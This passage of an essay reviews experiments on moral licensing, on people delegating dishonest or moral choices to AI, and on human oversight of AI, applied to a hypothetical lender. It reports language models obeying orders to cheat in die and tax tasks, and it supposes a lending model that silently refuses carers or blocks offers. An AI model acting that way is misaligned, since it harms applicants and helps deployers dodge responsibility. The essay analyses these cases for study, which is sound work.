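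*Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) found the opposite. The researchers hired online workers to make market research calls and report how each call went. They secretly owned the phone numbers, so they could see which calls the workers had really made. Workers who learned about the employer's good works misreported, on average, 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Signing an honour code reduced that number by 0.54. Neither measure stopped workers from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned.

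In a separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, Burbano and Chiles found that people felt worse about lying to an employer that did good. Licensing would require people to feel that they themselves were doing good, and the respondents didn't feel that. Burbano and Chiles also point out that List and Momeni's main result was statistically significant only for the message that mentioned the workers.

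The two experiments are compatible if people feel that a good deed excuses a later lapse only when they can see the deed as their own. A vendor that tells loan officers "you are making lending fairer" would then be taking a bigger risk than one that tells them the model ignores ethnicity. This is a guess based on one phrase in one experiment, but a vendor could test it cheaply.

### A company that says it rewards merit

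Castilla and Benard studied something closer to a label on a lending model in *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (2010). They had 229 people, mostly business students with experience as managers, play a manager at a fictional company. Half read company values that stressed fair rewards based on performance. The others read values that stressed regular evaluation and the manager's discretion. Everyone ticked the statements they agreed with, then divided $1,000 in bonuses among three employees. Two of the employees, Michael and Patricia, had equally good reviews, and the third had a weaker one.

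Under the merit values, the man received $46 more than the equally good woman. Under the other values, the woman received $51 more than the man. The pattern appeared again among 115 new participants when the weaker employee was a woman, with gaps of $34 and $47.

The merit statement clearly moved money towards the man, but the comparison group favoured the equally good woman by about as much. The experiment therefore shows that a statement about fairness can fail to produce fair pay and can shift pay in favour of men. It is weaker evidence that such a statement biases a manager who would otherwise be even-handed.

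Castilla and Benard suggest that the merit values made people feel unbiased and so less guarded, but they didn't test this explanation. They note that ticking the values resembles Monin and Miller's method, except that the statements were about the company instead of the participant's own beliefs. If they are right, a lender's staff might gain credentials just by agreeing that the lender is fair.

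The effect was smaller for hiring, promotion and dismissal than for bonuses. Castilla and Benard had expected this because colleagues can see who gets promoted, but few know each other's bonuses. Castilla's later research supports their reasoning. WAPPP Wire's *Achieving meritocracy in workplace* (2016) reports that once the people who set pay had to account for their process and results, demographic differences in bonuses were no longer significant.

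This seems to conflict with the finding that licensing is stronger when people are watched, but the audiences were probably doing different things. People who have just seen a good deed may give the next act the benefit of the doubt, but anyone who compares the bonuses of men and women with equal reviews will find the gap whatever the manager's reputation. Announcing that it chose a fair model could therefore encourage lapses at a lender, while publishing its refusal rates for carers should discourage them.

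A reputation for fairness can also affect onlookers. ACM-W Europe's *The Moral Credential Effect* describes research by Kaiser and colleagues in which people were less likely to perceive discrimination at organisations with diversity programmes, even when it had occurred. This effect differs from licensing because the onlookers weren't excusing their own conduct and didn't need to have done anything good first. But it still bears on moral vigilance, which starts with noticing a problem.

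### Borrowing a machine's good conduct

Someone else's good behaviour can make people feel licensed to behave worse. In five studies, Kouchaki's *Vicarious Moral Licensing* (2011) found that people were more willing to express prejudiced attitudes after members of their own group had shown they were unprejudiced. Kuper and Bott left this work out of their analysis because it isn't licensing in the usual sense, so we don't know how well the effect would hold up under their corrections.

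Kouchaki's participants belonged to the same group as the people whose good conduct gave them a sense of moral credit. It is unclear whether a loan officer feels a similar connection to a model. She may see it as a tool, like the spreadsheet it replaced, and take no moral credit for what it does. But if everyone in the office calls it "our model" and the lender presents its refusals as proof of the company's principles, she may come to see its conduct as her team's.

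The decision to buy an AI system could excuse later lapses more directly, because choosing an ethical supplier could itself count as a good deed. Kuper and Bott describe a study by Mazar and Zhong in which participants who had the chance to buy environmentally friendly products later shared less money with another person and stole more. However, the experiment that measured stealing had only 81 participants, and Urban, Bahník and Kohlová didn't find this licensing effect when they looked for it in 1,274 people.

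A lender that already has something dubious in mind might also buy the model for that reason. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, told some participants they would have to do something that could look racist, such as declining to hire a Black applicant. These participants first tried to show that they weren't racist, for instance by expressing greater racial sensitivity. A survey might therefore find that harsh lending is more common among firms that had bought ethical AI, even if the purchase had changed nobody's behaviour.

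### When one good deed leads to another

People also like to be consistent, so one good deed can make another more likely. Donnelly (2024), in a lecture titled *Moral Licensing*, lists conditions that researchers have proposed for each response. Good deeds that are recent or concrete, or that required no sacrifice, tend to lead to licensing. People tend to go on behaving well if they made a sacrifice to do the good deed, see it as a sign of their character, or see it as a commitment to a value rather than as progress towards a goal. Donnelly adds that the matter is not well understood, and some of these conditions come from single studies.

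The manager in our earlier example gave up a cheaper model for the sake of fairness, so she may be less likely to approve harsh debt collection than a manager who got the same fair model at no extra cost. Many lenders will be in the second manager's position, because built-in values come with whatever model they buy. But a lender that never had to choose has hardly done a good deed, so it may not feel licensed to behave worse later.

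Outside pressure to behave well could make later lapses more likely. Yam and colleagues, in research described by Chicago Booth, studied employees in China and the United States who did more for their coworkers than their jobs required. Those who did so because the company pushed them felt more entitled afterwards, which led to misconduct such as taking things from the office. Staff at a lender that bought a fair model only to satisfy a regulator might similarly feel that they had done enough.

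None of the experiments described here involved an AI that behaved well, so applying their results to people who deploy AI is an inference. The delegation experiments in the next section do involve AI, but they test what people will let a machine do for them.

A direct test could adapt Monin and Miller's second experiment. One group of managers would choose between two lending models, with the fair one so much better that nearly everyone picks it. A second group would receive the fair model without a choice, and a third would receive an identical model with no advertised values. All the managers would then decide whether to approve a harsh debt-collection policy. If those who chose the fair model approved the policy more often than those who were given it, making the choice would have licensed the harsher decision. If those who were given the fair model approved the policy more often than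 those given the unlabelled one, the model's advertised values would have licensed that decision without any choice by the managers. Lower approval in either comparison would suggest that managers were acting consistently with their earlier choice or the model's values.

This would take about 2,100 managers if they decided in private and the effect was as small as 0.15. It would take fewer than 200 if they had to announce both decisions to the same colleagues and the effect matched the 0.51 estimated by Rotella et al.

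## Experiments in which people hand a moral choice to an AI

In their model, Ao and Wu assume that acting through an AI doesn't change how a person feels about exploiting others. Psychologists and economists have tested this assumption by letting people pass real choices to machines. The participants resemble deployers more than overseers, because they decide whether to use a machine, or tell it what to do, before it acts for them. Hardly any of them learned anything about the machine's values, so the results are mainly evidence about how people use AI in general.

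### Setting a goal for a machine that can cheat

The largest set of experiments is in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen, reported each result and earned one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Cheating on this task predicts dishonesty elsewhere, such as dodging fares on public transport.

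In the first experiment, with 597 people, one group reported the die rolls themselves and three groups had to leave the reporting to a machine. The first of these three wrote rules for what the machine should report for each number on the die. The second chose whether to train the machine on examples that were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment, with 801 people, people assigned a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves instead, and about half did. The results for people who used the machine were nearly the same in both experiments.

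| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | about 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine worked out the rest, because she hasn't spelled out the lie as she would by writing "if the die shows 1, report 6". The researchers also asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt but found no clear pattern in the answers, so their explanation is based on what participants did.

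A manager at our lender gives a similar instruction when she tells a model to keep defaults as low as possible. The model might then refuse carers, though she never asked it to. But the participants could work out that more profit meant false reports, whereas the manager may have no idea how her goal will affect carers.

The 15% figure probably overstates how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so about 14% of people setting it at random would have counted as honest. Random settings can't explain the whole result, though, because they would also have put only 14% of people at full profit. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group cheated as much as they could. Köbis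 and colleagues also found the same pattern when they analysed the size of the reported numbers and when they changed the labels on the dial.

The researchers had expected more people to use the machine when it offered an easier way to cheat, but about half used it regardless of how they had to instruct it. Most people don't seem to have looked for an excuse to cheat, though many used one once they had it.

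No one in these two experiments set a goal for a human assistant, so the drop in honesty could come from giving vague orders to anyone, human or AI.

### Written instructions, and who carries them out

Köbis and colleagues then compared machines with people by asking 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model, each of which would report the die rolls for them. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask the machine to cheat significantly more than the human.

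In a follow-up with 695 people, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then told a human or machine agent how much of it to declare. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross. Here participants did want the machine to be slightly less honest, declaring 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for the human agent. The difference was statistically significant, but people who read the instructions without knowing which agent they were for didn't notice it.

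The human and AI agents differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents fully complied only about 40% of the time in the die task and 26% of the time in the tax task, even though they earned a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. The language models complied about 95% and 61% of the time. In the tax task, people and models were equally likely to ignore the order and declare everything (35%), but another 39% of the people cheated only a little, compared with 4% of the models' responses.

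A human assistant who objects to a dishonest order is exercising moral vigilance, which a firm loses if it replaces her with an obedient machine. Built-in values are meant to replace some of that vigilance, but in these experiments they often failed to, though the models tested are now old (GPT-4 from 2023, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 from 2024).

Köbis and colleagues also tried three messages as guardrails. The most general was "Remember that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity", which they based on values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic claimed for their models. Another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest banned misreporting outright. They put each message either in the system instructions, which users don't see, or at the end of the user's own instructions.

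GPT-4 became mostly honest in all six cases. The three newer models still mostly cheated in the die task unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's instructions. The ban also worked best in the tax task, but milder messages at the end of the user's instructions worked fairly well there too, except with Llama.

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests on current models, so we can't tell from them how often a model would obey such an order today. They do show that in 2024 a deployer could not have predicted from a developer's general commitment to honesty whether the model would obey a particular dishonest order.

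### What participants knew about the machine

Before participants wrote their instructions, Köbis and colleagues showed them a short video in which the machine carried out honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest orders, so they had good reason to think it would do whatever they asked. The researchers didn't test whether people change their instructions when told that a machine has values. Someone who had seen the machine refuse might have given an honest order, or might have looked for wording that got round the refusal.

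In a supplementary experiment, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. This suggests that people who want to cheat would avoid a machine with visible values if they had an alternative.

*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, is the closest test of a visible moral cue. Telling people what behaviour each setting would produce didn't reduce cheating, but wording that drew attention to the moral side of the choice did. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis gives the example of a setting called "maximize cheating", which people choose less often than one called "maximize profit".

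That label describes people's own choice as dishonest, which is different from describing the machine as honest. A manager who reads "maximize refusals of carers" on a dial learns something about what she is doing, but she may learn only that she needn't worry if she reads that the model is fair. Still, the result is some evidence that moral language attached to a machine can make people more careful, and a later section discusses a practical use for it.

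To test visible values with the same method, researchers would need a machine that refuses some orders, so that they could describe it truthfully. For example, it might refuse to use applicants' sex but still offer a profitable setting that excludes carers. Half the participants would learn about the refusals before setting the dial. All participants could look up who would lose out at each setting, and the researchers would count how many did.

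### Choosing which children to help

People in the die task gained money by cheating. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, removed that motive by having people choose between two donations, neither of which affected their own pay. By default, $5 went towards a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. Participants could change this to a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children.

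Before choosing, participants could pass the decision to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant. If they did, they would never find out which donation the researchers made. The two experiments had 5,639 participants. The first used mostly students in Karlsruhe, and the second used samples resembling the German and American populations. Some people in the second experiment only imagined the choice, while the others knew the researchers would pay out about one donation in ten.

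| Group | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donations | 17.0% | 6.75% |
| General public, real donations | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| General public, imagined donations | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| General public, both combined | 27.8% | 18.3% |

In both experiments, people delegated more often to the AI than to a person. When the donation was real, they became more willing to delegate to the AI and less willing to delegate to a person. Most people say in surveys that they would rather have humans make moral decisions, but they may feel differently when they have to make the decision themselves.

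Hüholt and Szech asked the students why they had delegated. Of those who chose the AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who chose a person. Those who chose the AI were less likely to say they wanted to hand over responsibility (19%, compared with 44%).

These percentages can mislead because about 68 students delegated to the AI and only 27 to a person. About the same number wanted to hand over responsibility, 13 of those who chose the AI and 12 of those who chose a person. But about 30 thought the AI would choose better, while only one thought so of another participant. Going by the reasons students gave, most of the extra delegation to the AI therefore came from confidence in its judgement.

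They had little basis for this confidence, because Hüholt and Szech had told them nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves, so it had no special moral skill.

The second experiment suggests that some of the confidence was self-serving. Participants rated the AI's ability to make moral decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to it gave an average rating of 2.81 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was imaginary. Those who could delegate only to a person averaged 2.47 in both cases. Being offered an AI wouldn't explain why the rating was higher when the donation was real, though it might make people think the AI competent. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people think better of the AI's morality when doing so helps them justify avoiding a hard choice.

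The effect is small, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. People also gave their ratings after deciding, so they may have raised their opinion of the AI to justify their decision. This would still matter for a lender, because a manager who wants to feel good about buying a model may judge its later decisions too kindly.

People who delegated felt 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and those who delegated to an AI felt a further 0.24 points less responsible. But people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegating reduced their sense of responsibility. The experiments with overseers in the next section are better evidence on whether it did.

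People were most likely to delegate the choices they found difficult. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. If loan officers behave similarly, they will decide the straightforward applications themselves and leave the difficult ones, such as a parent with a two-year gap in employment, to the model, even though their own judgement is most useful in those cases.

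### Waiting longer in order to involve ChatGPT

Someone who hands a hard donation decision to an AI may want a better outcome, but that motive is less likely in a dictator game, where one person divides money and the other must accept the result. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave participants $10 to divide and let them involve ChatGPT, although this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% of participants involved it, and they gave the recipient significantly less money.

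This could have happened because participants felt further away from the recipient when something else delivered the money, or because ChatGPT influenced the amount. To rule out these explanations, Tontrup and Sprigman had a control group follow the same steps with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT. The program put the same distance between participant and recipient, but participants would have little reason to think of it as an agent that could take the blame. The comparison was meant to isolate the responsibility that people assign to ChatGPT.

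People who usually care more about others were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT. This makes it less likely that those who chose it gave less simply because they were greedier to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman explain that people who care more about others would feel worse about keeping most of the money, so they have more to gain from sharing the blame. Participants who considered the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to use it.

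At our lender, the officer who hates turning down carers may therefore be the keenest to let the model do it, while a colleague who doesn't mind doesn't need the model as an excuse. The lender would then lose the vigilance of the person most likely to object.

Of these experiments, the comparison between ChatGPT and the plain program comes closest to varying how much moral agency people see in a machine. But ChatGPT is also famous and can hold a conversation, unlike the plain program, and the experiment wasn't about ChatGPT's values. A participant might blame ChatGPT because it seems clever, regardless of what she thinks of its ethics.

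### When delegation makes people more generous

Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, by contrast, found that people in the dictator game were more generous when they acted through an AI than when they divided the money themselves. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where they work, reported these first results in July.

Terrucha and Köbis also tested three games in which each player's earnings depend on what the other does: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Delegation reduced cooperation in all three games. Participants kept full control, because they wrote the rules or prompts, set the goals or chose the training data. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, which suggests that they used the AI to do well in the game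 as much as to ease their conscience.

RC Trust gives no effect sizes, and 3,200 is the planned number of participants, so these results may change. For now, results from the dictator game conflict. Timing may be part of the reason, because Terrucha and Köbis's participants told an agent how to behave before it acted, and someone writing a rule for dividing money may think harder about what is fair. In Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT delivered a single payment.

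An earlier experiment supports the idea that deciding in advance can help. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and Suchon (2022) studied a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the agents work as a commitment, so once the game starts, people can't give in to temptation or stop contributing because they feel betrayed.

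Later research on such games drew more cautious conclusions. *How artificial delegates can help us act more socially*, from Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reports that artificial delegates can amplify people's social intentions but don't guarantee that the group will succeed.

A lender could benefit from this kind of commitment. If its managers agree on a fair policy for carers and build it into the model, an officer who is tired or under pressure can't quietly abandon it. But the commitment would also preserve any harm the managers overlooked.

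### Whether other people accept the excuse

People have more reason to hand a moral choice to a machine if others punish them less for bad outcomes when they do. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people solve puzzles that could earn money for somebody else. Each could submit their own answers or rely on a substitute, which was an algorithm in one group and another participant in the other. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the participants. The person whose money was at stake decided in advance how much to raise or lower the solver's pay in each case, by up to €4.

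When the answer was wrong, people in the algorithm group gave an average of €0.85 to someone who had answered personally and €1.30 to someone whose algorithm had answered. In the group with human substitutes, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the answer was right, delegating to either kind of substitute made no significant difference to the amount given.

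This is weak evidence that machines work better as excuses than people do. The €0.45 difference only just reached statistical significance, and Feier and colleagues didn't test whether it was larger than the €0.10 difference in the other group. Participants didn't exploit the difference either, since the shares who delegated to the algorithm (56%) and to a person (46%) weren't significantly different. The mistake was also a wrong answer to a puzzle, which is very different from deliberately treating someone unfairly.

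People may judge unfair treatment more strictly when it comes from a machine. Hüholt and Szech cite an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people gave smaller rewards for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States, across two experiments, how socially appropriate various ways of splitting money were. People rated the splits as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did, although the most common answer stayed the same. They also thought it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer than a person's.

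*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examined advice rather than delegation. Its experiment is still the most useful for the question of built-in values, because it varied whether the AI recommended a selfish or a generous choice. People chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first received advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, to take one of the two options. Then 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point spent took three from the chooser.

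Evaluators spent 5.4 points on average to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to be generous, and 4.3 if the person had followed advice to be selfish. They held people slightly more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, but whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment.

So an AI that warns its user about harm to others can make that user more accountable. If our lender's manager went ahead despite the model's warning about carers, her board would probably judge her more harshly, provided it knew about the warning. She could expect some leniency if the model had recommended the policy.

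### Whether a moral AI makes a better excuse

One might infer from these findings that people would more readily use an AI to avoid responsibility if they believed it was moral. Many of Hüholt and Szech's participants justified delegating by saying that the AI would decide better, though they knew nothing about it. A published constitution or a good fairness score would give them an actual reason to believe that. Hüholt and Szech expect that more information about the AI might increase delegation, but they didn't test this.

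The way vendors describe built-in values may add to the appeal of handing a moral choice to an AI. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) compared two jobs an AI could do: ensuring that people follow moral rules, and making moral decisions. In a study with 302 participants, the average preference for an AI was 46.9 for compliance and 34.5 for decisions. When the job was compliance, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% when it was making decisions. Niszczota and Antoniou's participants didn't mind a machine rejecting unfair offers, although they disliked it dividing the money. A vendor who says a lending model "applies our fairness rules" makes its job sound like compliance, even if the model is deciding who gets a loan.

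For deliberate wrongdoing, however, the inference looks weak. A model whose values work would refuse to falsify a report or discriminate by ethnicity, so a manager who wanted to do either couldn't hand the task to the model and use it as an excuse. People who had a choice of agents preferred dishonest ones, and moral wording made them cheat less.

The excuse is more plausible for harms that the model's values don't cover. Suppose the manager asks for fewer defaults, and the model turns down carers without comment. She has seen it refuse to use an applicant's sex, so she assumes it would have objected if anything else were wrong. She may sincerely believe this, and needn't have wanted an excuse. She could hardly reason this way about an ordinary scoring program, because nobody expects one to object to anything.

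No experiment has tested whether people treat a moral AI's silence as approval. Leib and colleagues' evaluators were lenient after an AI had recommended the selfish choice, a much clearer signal than silence. Participants in all these experiments also made brief decisions about small sums, usually involving strangers. A manager has months to notice what the model is doing, and she may be legally accountable whatever she believed about it. But she also has a salary and a career to protect, which gives her a stronger reason than a few cents to believe that the model would have objected.

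## Experiments with people who oversee an AI

Participants in the delegation experiments gave a machine instructions and then let it act. An overseer has to notice when something is going wrong while the AI works, and step in. Researchers have measured how responsible overseers feel, how hard they try and how many mistakes they catch, and these measures don't always rise and fall together.

### An AI that takes options away

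Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each participant saw ten short flight videos in which the drone faced a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the others, an AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine videos, the AI always left a safe action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

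People left with one action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Among the other groups, having two, four or six actions to choose from made no detectable difference. Hüholt and Szech let participants choose whether to delegate, but Faas and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the restriction itself caused the drop in felt responsibility. It may have done so partly by sparing these participants earlier crashes.

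The single-action group unsurprisingly made better and faster decisions, since the AI had left only the right answer on the screen. More surprisingly, cutting the choice from six actions to two didn't measurably improve accuracy.

These participants could still reject the one action left, but did so only about 3% of the time. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so Faas and colleagues regard the option to reject as a "pseudo-choice". A loan officer is in much the same position if she can only confirm the model's refusal or leave the file in the queue.

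Built-in limits usually restrict the AI rather than the overseer. If a lending model won't use ethnicity, the loan officer can still grant the loan, refuse it or phone the applicant. Having two options was enough to keep people feeling responsible for the drone, so a limit that leaves all the officer's options open should do little to weaken her sense of responsibility.

That changes if she can act only through the model. Suppose an offer can't go out unless the model drafts it, and the model won't draft offers for applicants with gaps in their employment, a restriction the vendor presents as protection against irresponsible lending. The restriction applies to the model's own actions, but it also removes the officer's option to approve those applicants, which makes the drone experiment a much closer comparison.

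Faas and colleagues also found that participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible. They conclude that people treated the AI as a moral agent, and worry that an overseer who does this may assume a recommendation is based on moral thinking when it isn't. I find the worry more convincing than the evidence for it, because people also say that faulty brakes were responsible for an accident without thinking the brakes had a conscience.

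People can feel less responsible without paying less attention. Participants explained their decisions in writing after each video, and according to Faas and colleagues, these answers showed that they stayed engaged throughout. The task was also a short simulation with nothing at stake, and the participants were not trained overseers.

### More blame for the human beside an AI

Another set of experiments suggests the opposite. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine a team of two, either a human and an AI or two humans, that processes loan applications. In the scenario, an internal investigation found the team at fault but did not identify which member had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members with a slider. The table shows the average share,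 out of 100, that they gave to the human, or to the first human in the all-human team.

| What the team did wrong | Whom participants judged | Human working with an AI | Human working with a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminated (first study) | Themselves | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified clients' finances | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| Misfiled applications | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Lent more than clients could repay | Themselves | 59 | 48 |
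| Discriminated (fourth study) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminated (fourth study) | Themselves | 56 | 45 |

On average, participants took a larger share of the blame alongside an AI than alongside a colleague. The difference was between 7 and 14 points in every comparison, for both serious and minor harms. This is the opposite of responsibility shifting, even though participants had an obvious chance to blame the machine.

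In the first study, people working with an AI gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility. Their answers varied more than those of people with a human colleague, so some probably accepted nearly all of it and others hardly any.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that an AI seems to lack autonomy. People regard it as carrying out a narrow task within limits someone else has set, so they see the human as the one who could have decided otherwise. In the second study, participants rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility. However, they rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have been justifying the answer they had just given.

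This explanation also fits the drone experiment. The overseer with only one available action had no real freedom and felt less responsible, whereas the officer working with an AI seems freer than the AI and gets more of the blame.

If the effect depends on perceived freedom, it might weaken when people see the AI as having values of its own. A vendor that says its model cares about fairness makes the model sound like a colleague who makes choices. An officer working with it might then feel that the model had exercised some of the moral judgement. This is an inference, since Nyilasy and colleagues didn't vary what participants knew about the AI's values. They do suggest that the effect might reverse if people thought the AI had broad authority to act.

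Two details of their work complicate the inference. They list guardrails among the things that make an AI seem less autonomous, so people who see a refusal as obedience to a rule may still hold the human responsible. In the fourth study, they also asked participants how much of a mind the other team member had, including whether it could tell right from wrong. Participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in a human colleague, but this difference didn't explain how they divided responsibility. Seeming to know right from wrong may therefore shift little responsibility from the officer to the AI, unless the AI also seems free to act on that knowledge.

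A vendor who says "the model applies your fairness rules" might thus leave more responsibility with the lender than one who says "the model has its own sense of fairness". But people are also more willing to give an AI a job that sounds like applying rules, as we saw with delegation.

All these cases were imaginary, and Nyilasy and colleagues hadn't preregistered the studies by publicly committing to an analysis plan beforehand. The studies measured what people said about responsibility, not what they did. An officer who expects to be blamed may read files more carefully, but she may also turn down every doubtful applicant to protect herself, which would be worse for the carers.

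### A better AI and less effort

The best-known evidence on effort is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which applicants were good at maths. Recruiters worked alone or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or practically always. He told those with an AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus.

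The table shows the results for the 32 applications after the practice, worked out from his estimated effects.

| Help the recruiter had | Seconds per application | Recruiter's decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 72% |
| AI that was right 75% of the time | 30 | 75% |
| AI that was right 85% of the time | 19 | 74% |
| AI that was practically always right | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed its advice more often. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. The better AI reduced effort only relative to the worse one, which had made recruiters try harder than usual. For a lender that already has attentive officers, this result is much less alarming than the paper's title suggests.

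The evidence for a difference in accuracy is weaker still. Recruiters with the worse AI made the right decision one percentage point more often than those with the better one, which could easily be chance. The gap was borderline significant when Dell'Acqua used a ten-point score that also counted how confident recruiters were. The number of times they clicked to reveal more about an applicant didn't differ significantly either. Yet *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary from Dell'Acqua's own HBS AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the worse AI outperformed those with the better one.

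Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% on its own, but the recruiters' interventions brought that down to 74%. He would therefore take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

That is sensible advice when the only question is who is good at maths. An officer who objects to refusing loans to carers is asking whether the lender should treat a gap in employment this way, and nobody can settle that by comparing how accurately she and the model predict repayment.

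Collins noticed that Dell'Acqua described one AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the other as performing "well" with "some mistakes". He suspects that recruiters responded to such words more than to the percentages. If he is right, a vendor could change how hard officers work by changing how its brochure describes the AI. But the recruiters had also tried their AI on eight applications, so they may have been responding to what they saw it do.

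Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how a description could have this effect. Let C be the effort of checking an application, as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. A recruiter checks only if the probability that the applicant is good, given the AI's advice, is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, she checks when she is 70% sure the applicant is good, but not when she is 85% sure. A reassuring label that moved her from 70% to 85% would stop her checking, even though the AI was no better. Dell'Acqua proves the reverse, that people who underrate an AI check more and decide better. His proof assumes that people who check always get the answer right, but his recruiters were far from always right.

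### People who reject good advice

Overseers can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. In both samples, people rejected correct advice from an AI significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. They followed incorrect advice at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

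These figures don't count errors in which someone overlooks a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Built-in values seem more likely to cause these errors than the ones counted, if officers take the lack of a warning about carers as approval.

A larger experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gives more support to the worry. Its 2,784 participants did a labelling task in which an AI suggested answers, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors if correcting took extra effort, and also if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A reputation for good values could plausibly create such an attitude. But people who already like AI may differ from others in other ways, so this doesn't show that improving a model's reputation would make the same person correct it less.

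### Telling professionals that an AI is fair

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) comes closest so far to the direct test described at the start. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well or repaid a lot.

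One group decided alone. A second group had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues told this group that relying on the AI ensured they would not discriminate on those grounds. A third group had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and neither influenced them much. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to the AI's advice rather than too much trust in it.

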